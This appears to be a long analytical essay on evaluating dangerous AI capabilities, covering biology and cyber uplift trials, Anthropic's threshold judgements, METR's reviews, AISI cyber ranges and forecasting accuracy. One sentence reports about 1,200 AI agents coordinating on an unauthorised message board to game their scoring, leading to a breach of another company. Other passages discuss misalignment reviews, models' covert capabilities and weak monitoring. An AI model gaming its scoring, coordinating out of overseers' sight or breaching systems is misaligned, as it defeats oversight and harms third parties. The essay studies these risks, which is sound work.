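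In the winter of 2025–26, the best models scored near 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Those scores probably still overstated how much the models sped up experienced programmers, but a trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most can't show by how much.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

METR's March note also describes a more direct check of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark uses automatic tests, whereas in a real project, maintainers (the people in charge of the code) read a change before accepting it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what wrote the changes.

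Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

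METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any code that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on this, because it found many SWE-bench Verified tests that reject correct fixes. But when METR had maintainers review failed code for 27 issues, they would have accepted it for only one, so the assumption probably explains little of the gap.

Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That result is weak, because it largely disappears when METR includes only models that led the field when they came out.

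So the score overstated how much of the code was ready to use. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. Many of the rejections were also for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Those faults matter a great deal to someone who has to maintain the code for years, but very little to an attacker whose program has to work once. The automatic score could therefore be a better guide to cyberattacks than the reviewers' decisions.

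### Novices in a laboratory

The lower biological thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern help for people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such help in summer 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters.

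Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who pull ahead at an early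 step tend to stay ahead at the next ones.

o3 beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but novices using it performed far below expert level. Forecasters expected less than expert performance but still overestimated the novices, predicting that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it.

But o3 had also failed more than half of that test's questions. An expert can spot many of the wrong answers and ask again, while a novice may spend a week following one. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same thing. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request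 the right ones.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high.

### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. Their overall accuracy was more than 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the internet-only group.

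Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 figure and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That conclusion still looks right when the actual increase in accuracy is used instead.

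On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2 percent, and o3 alone scored 43.8 percent in earlier testing. On a molecular biology test, AI models alone scored 49 percent, while novices using them scored 25 percent. In both cases, novices using AI scored well below the models alone, even on the test's own questions.

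On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI by contrast scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8 percent to 21.1 percent. The model's score understated what people could do with it, perhaps because they could compare several models and keep asking questions. However, a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, and only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions in the study.

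Attack plans are harder to score than answers to questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon tested an unreleased model by having 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which involved AI.

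The experts rated the model's instructions expert-level or better in 19 percent of the biology cases and in 26 to 69 percent of cases in the other fields. Gupta and colleagues had set the threshold at 10 percent, so the model counted as expert-level in all four fields. Yet they found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, and biology showed the least uplift of any field. The model therefore improved the 139 biology participants' plans less than the quality of its instructions suggested.

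A finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out some help. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. If the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement in each comparison, and the two were independent, it would detect both only 64 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

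### Know-how, messy evidence and other people

Biologists often attribute such gaps to tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practising or watching others and rarely write down. Active Site's trial gives some support for this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

Other results from the trial suggest that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many biologists assume. For example, 55 percent of the people who had only the internet succeeded at growing cells, a standard example of a skill thought to need a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy.

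Benchmarks also tend to give models cleaner information than people have at work. In November 2026 OpenAI published 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that other benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Those charts and images may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that laboratory workers deal with every day.

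A task can also be hard because of the people around it. Barres, Barton and colleagues call this organisational difficulty in *Harder Than the Task* (November 2026). In their example, a personnel officer has to work out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the officer has to gather the facts from a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some of the information is confidential.

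Barres and colleagues found that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23 percent) claim to include any organisational difficulty, and almost none involve working with colleagues. This is good evidence of a gap in the benchmarks, but they did not measure how much worse models do when tasks include such difficulty. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models and might benefit from demand for new benchmarks.

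Organisational difficulty matters to forecasts of danger mainly when an attack needs many people, because a lone attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. AI agents may also be able to organise themselves. Barres and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to try to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

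### Ability that weak prompting hides

Under-elicitation means getting worse performance from a model than it is capable of, because of poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts. It can lower trial results as well as benchmark scores, because participants who use a model badly make it look less useful than it would be to a skilled user.

Models alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, though the models could have commented on photographs of their experiments. Becker and colleagues note that the programmers used little of the computing power available to them, and that untried methods might have made the AI more reliable.

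It is less clear that practice would have helped. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. METR's programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. But a serious attacker might spend months learning to use a model, or recruit someone who already knows how, and neither trial included people like that.

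### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The most common objection to a disappointing trial is that it tested old models. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that a four-person team needed more than a year to set it up, and that four leading models came out during the trial. Even the newest model participants could use is now more than 15 months old. Other trials have the same problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants that ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

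The organiser proposes running a large trial every six months and using benchmarks to judge the models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million. Finding skilled staff is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. The plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it has released them for anyone to download.

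There is some evidence that the laboratory result is out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the trial's tasks than models from mid-2025, which removes one of the obstacles the novices faced. But accuracy of advice is still a test score, and a new trial would be needed to show whether novices now succeed more often.

The reply also has a weakness, because people can use it against any trial that finds no effect. It would be stronger with an estimate of how long real usefulness lags behind the scores. Models passed 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024. In early 2025 they still slowed METR's programmers down, and by late 2025 they were probably speeding them up. That suggests a lag of about a year, though the estimate depends on one small group of programmers and a trial that METR considers unreliable. If the lag in biology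 is similar, a null result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about what novices can do with the models of December 2026.

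## How AI developers have judged thresholds when tests ran out

A trial like Active Site's takes longer to organise and run than AI companies take to replace their models. Companies therefore choose a new model's safeguards mainly from quicker tests, which are reassuring as long as the model does badly. Anthropic twice had to decide how to release a model that had done too well for the tests to be reassuring. Poor results can also stop being reassuring when the next model arrives. In December 2026 the British government reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the government's hardest test network, but that the next model did so in every completed run.

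### Claude Opus 4 and the lower biological threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which it had never used before. They included filters that block dangerous biological questions and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the lower of its two biological thresholds. It had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it used the safeguards as a precaution.

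The closest judgment rested on a small uplift trial, described in Anthropic's safety report for Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent. Those who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic estimated that the risk would stay acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

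That caution was justified, because each group had only eight to ten people and Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 points. If the true average without AI were 12 percent instead of 25, the ratio would be above 5. But the trial couldn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold either, because the plans still had critical failures and nobody tried to carry one out. Active Site's laboratory trial, which began a few months later, found no clear benefit for novices who used models released around the same time as Opus 4.

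A precaution also has to work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its filters for eleven months. The company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but no higher than "low".

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again under ASL-3, the hard question was whether the model had crossed the threshold for AI research. At the time, a model crossed it if it could do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company had set scores on several automated tests and would consider a model that fell below them safely short of the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had "roughly reached" those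 scores.

According to Anthropic's February risk report, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of an internal set of tasks in which models improve machine-learning code. On another set, based on scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613, just above the rule-out line of 0.6, which the tests' designer had chosen by judgement. Opus 4.6 still had room to improve on one test, where it solved about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. But Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Memo* (2026), that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the threshold.

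Anthropic didn't conclude that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The tests consisted almost entirely of short tasks with clear goals, and a junior researcher's job involves more than that. Anthropic relied instead on general impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it was. They said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

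METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. Five of the 16 respondents first gave a more worrying answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the model was unlikely to qualify and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that employees may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in a conversation, and that Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers implied more risk.

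A bigger problem was that the most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result, even though 40 percent is not "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent. It also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, since the programmers in its first trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

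Even a reliable finding that AI could not fully automate a researcher's job would not have ruled out an enormous speed-up in AI progress. METR objected that AI could do all the programming, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report (METR, 2026). It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic could not have cited that public use in February, because such evidence exists only after a release. When METR published its review in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview,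 which the review did not cover.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that the company's system for making such decisions had broken down. He considered every other company's system worse.

Anthropic had partly prepared for this situation. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, as its policy would require if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey therefore mattered less, because Anthropic would write the report whatever the staff answered. This approach is much easier to follow when the precaution is writing a report than it would be if the precaution were stopping development.

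### Zero Energy, a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The models had no human help.

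| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded a score of zero, and it could not have told from that score that OpenAI's next model would succeed every time.

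One possible reason is that an all-or-nothing test of a long attack doesn't show gradual improvement. In the 20-step attack described earlier, raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 99 percent raised the chance of finishing from about 1 to 82 percent. A run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

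Counting completed steps gives more warning than counting finished attacks. On an earlier and easier range with 32 steps, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Counting only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero.

Other tests had also registered some of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware:

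| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Sol scored 78.5 percent on it, and SecurityWeek reports that Astra scored 100 percent. The next model after Sol reached the danger threshold, but treating benchmark scores as progress toward that threshold would have put Sol almost four fifths of the way there, about one sixth of the way, or none of the way, depending on the test.

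OpenAI reached its own conclusion without needing Zero Energy. Before Astra's release, it announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The UK institute considers its own December results to support the rating for both Astra models. If the rating is right, Astra crossed the threshold while scoring 39 percent on FrontierCyber's Hard level and solving no Elite challenges. A forecaster who expected the threshold to be crossed at 100 percent on that benchmark would have predicted a later date.

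The test conditions limit how much the result adds. The AI Security Institute cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. That matters for the risk to the public but not much for the rating, which concerns what a model can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions two other caveats that do affect the rating. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

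The models would reach the Critical level if they could either attack hardened targets in new ways or exploit unknown flaws in many real critical systems. Even a single undefended simulation is reasonable evidence of the first ability, but much weaker evidence of the second.

### The argument that benchmarks no longer give upper bounds

A rule-out test is useful only if it gives an upper bound, a level of ability that the model has not reached. In 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that fixed benchmarks were ceasing to give such a bound. Researchers had faced this problem in early 2025 and responded with time horizons, uplift studies and harder tasks for AI agents. A year later, Opus 4.6 completed more than 80 percent of METR's time-horizon tasks, so METR could hardly tell how long a task had to be for the model to fail.

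Harder benchmarks are possible, but they keep getting more expensive. GPQA's price of around a hundred thousand dollars shocked many academics in 2024, and just timing people on 50 very long tasks could now cost more than a million. Building a benchmark also takes so long that models may master it before its designers finish. The researcher predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

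The alternatives also have weaknesses. Uplift studies take months. Forecasters may not know enough about a fast-moving field, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Independent reviewers could examine a company's confidential evidence, but such reviews were still at an early stage, and the public would have to trust the reviewers. The researcher worried most that people use all these methods to seek reassurance, which an accurate measurement will not provide if models do become dangerous.

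Commenters proposed replacing benchmarks with problems that nobody has solved. Each problem is a fair test only once, because its solution may end up in later models' training data, but several models could attempt a new batch at the same time. One commenter objected that switching to unsolved problems means admitting that AI already does everything people can do reliably and measurably. Another replied that the admission covers only things people can also do cheaply, since companies could still pay for harder conventional tests. A third thought that success at proving theorems would show little about other work, because it is a kind of search, as in chess or Go. That objection is strong for biological weapons, where a model that proves theorems may still give a novice bad advice in the lab.

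Others suggested testing models on real work that needs doing anyway, or in open-ended simulations such as running a company, where a better model can always score higher. Such scores can't saturate, but they don't show where the danger begins, so evaluators would still have to decide which score should worry them.

Zero Energy supports the researcher's point about time, since the institute spent five months building the range and models solved it the first time they tried. FrontierCyber's Elite level is a partial counterexample, because it is a fixed test that Astra failed completely. But OpenAI still classed Astra as Critical, so a test that models fail completely may be too hard to show that they are below the threshold.

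### Outside reviews of Anthropic's judgement

METR has tried the third alternative, independent review. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October it published a review of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend.

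The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their judgement therefore still depended on an upper bound on capability, which was becoming harder to establish with tests. Anthropic's argument also depends on one. According to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that they might.

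Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples withheld from the public, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

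In November METR published another review, this time of the August report's section on automated research, for which Anthropic had shared extensive confidential data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This conclusion is less reassuring than the earlier review's, but better access may not be the reason, because the two reviews addressed different questions. If the models had crossed the threshold by July, the public learned of the possibility almost four months later.

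### Recovering information from saturated tests

A saturated benchmark may still be useful if evaluators look at how models solve its tasks. When two students get full marks, a teacher can often tell from their working which would cope better with a harder exam. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), funded through the research fellowship LASR Labs, tested this idea on transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

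The researchers simulated saturation with tests whose results they already knew. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and selected the tasks that the three best models from one half-year had all solved. They then tried to predict how well each model from the next half-year did on the harder tasks, using only transcripts of correct answers to the easy ones. The tasks covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and the main test included 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

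The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and picks the one that suggests a more capable model. It reduced the average squared error from the baseline's 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of 5.3. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since the typical error fell from about 1.2 units on the capability scale to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it assumed that every new model was only as good as the average model of the previous half-year. A forecaster who allowed for half a year of normal progress would probably have beaten it too.

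Pairwise judging worked best in coding and cybersecurity, where the improvement was statistically significant. That is encouraging for threats like the one Zero Energy tests. But in cybersecurity, the error almost quadrupled when the researchers removed either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the transcripts, and companies often keep their models' reasoning secret. In a separate coding test, the method still beat the simple comparison for all six models whose reasoning was unavailable, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

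When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the judges compared them with non-reasoning models and underestimated their mathematical ability by two to three units. The average squared error was 6.2 for the reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for non-reasoning models released in the same half-year. Removing the reasoning text roughly halved the error. An evaluator who had used these judges to rule out a dangerous capability would have been most falsely reassured just as models made an unusually large advance.

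## How forecasts from benchmark scores have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are harder to check, and of the few that can be checked, some overestimated progress and others underestimated it.

### A survey about the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The 421 respondents were not a typical group. Nearly three quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

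| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close to the outcomes on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though on FrontierMath this was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's scores while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

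The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most closely tied to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely mistakes. Some argued from the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, a mistake about disclosure rather than model capability.

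The respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Some reasoned that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI still finds those arguments sound and doesn't know why scores stopped near 80 percent that year.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. About 87 percent of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, as did 77 percent of those for FrontierMath and 70 percent of those for Cybench, so respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well. They did worse on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only 58 percent of their ranges contained the actual figure, which was almost twice the median forecast.

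### Forecasts from 2021 to 2026

Earlier forecasters made much larger errors. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected 21 percent in June 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. These forecasts were far too low, although Steinhardt had found them surprisingly high. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent in September 2024. Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the forecasters had already underestimated progress in the first year. Steinhardt's own forecast in mid-2022 for the following summer was much better, and the MATH result fell at its 41st percentile, close to the middle.

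A 2022 tournament put similar questions to 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These low forecasts didn't come from a general pessimism about technology, since the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

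Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports extrapolation, but the comparison covered all 38 questions that had come due, many of which concerned things that change slowly.

The underestimates continued in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out in a comment on the results that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The progress that the median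 expert expected to take about five years therefore amounted to a handful of problems.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results up to October. In August 2025 Todd had expected 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the miss. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20, which is roughly true in log-odds.

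AI researchers' forecasts were less accurate for open math problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasters who tried to correct for such errors sometimes overcorrected. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week on METR's longer suite. If a working week means 40 hours, this result is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised guess, though the longer suite contains different tasks from the earlier one.

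*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By October Todd put the figure at 70 to 90 percent.

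### When AI would match expert virologists

The best-documented forecast of a capability linked to biological weapons was also much too late. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected AI to first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 matched a group of top virologists when researchers tested it in April 2025.

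Participants were partly wrong about models that already existed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. Beating the best team is harder, but forecasters who had known that result would probably not have expected it to take another six years.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. A government that accepted these estimates and the experts' forecast of when AI would match the team would have planned for the higher risk in the 2030s. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk had already risen in 2025.

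However, matching virologists on a test is still a benchmark result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The median virologist predicted 40 percent and the median superforecaster 16 percent, but only 5.2 percent did. This group overestimated how much such models would help novices in the laboratory, whereas earlier forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test.

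These errors partly offset each other for a forecaster who treats the test result as the threshold. Someone who expected expert-level scores in 2031, and assumed that novices would become dangerous at the same time, might still be roughly right about the novices. After seeing the trial's result, the participants expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Those numbers are too low if the participants again relied too much on the latest result, as many benchmark forecasters did.

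### Forecasts of companies' danger ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own models' risk ratings during 2025, on the four-level scale in the company's original framework.

| Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
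| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1. On the three questions with an answer, the respondents scored (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents had no skill, but they gave the lowest odds to the most important change. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology.

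A company's rating can also reflect caution rather than measured danger, because the company can raise it before it has firm evidence that a model is dangerous. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes OpenAI's statement at the release of GPT-5 that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm. A forecaster who predicted a rating correctly may therefore have predicted only how cautious the company would be.

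Forecasts about automated AI research have a different problem, because estimates of how far the automation has got vary widely between sources. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project judged that reality was behind this pace at the end of 2025, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters discussed how much AI was speeding up coding alone by mid-2026. One of them took the factor of 1.04 from METR's programmer trial as a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4. They settled on 2.

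### A straight line and an S-curve on the same benchmark

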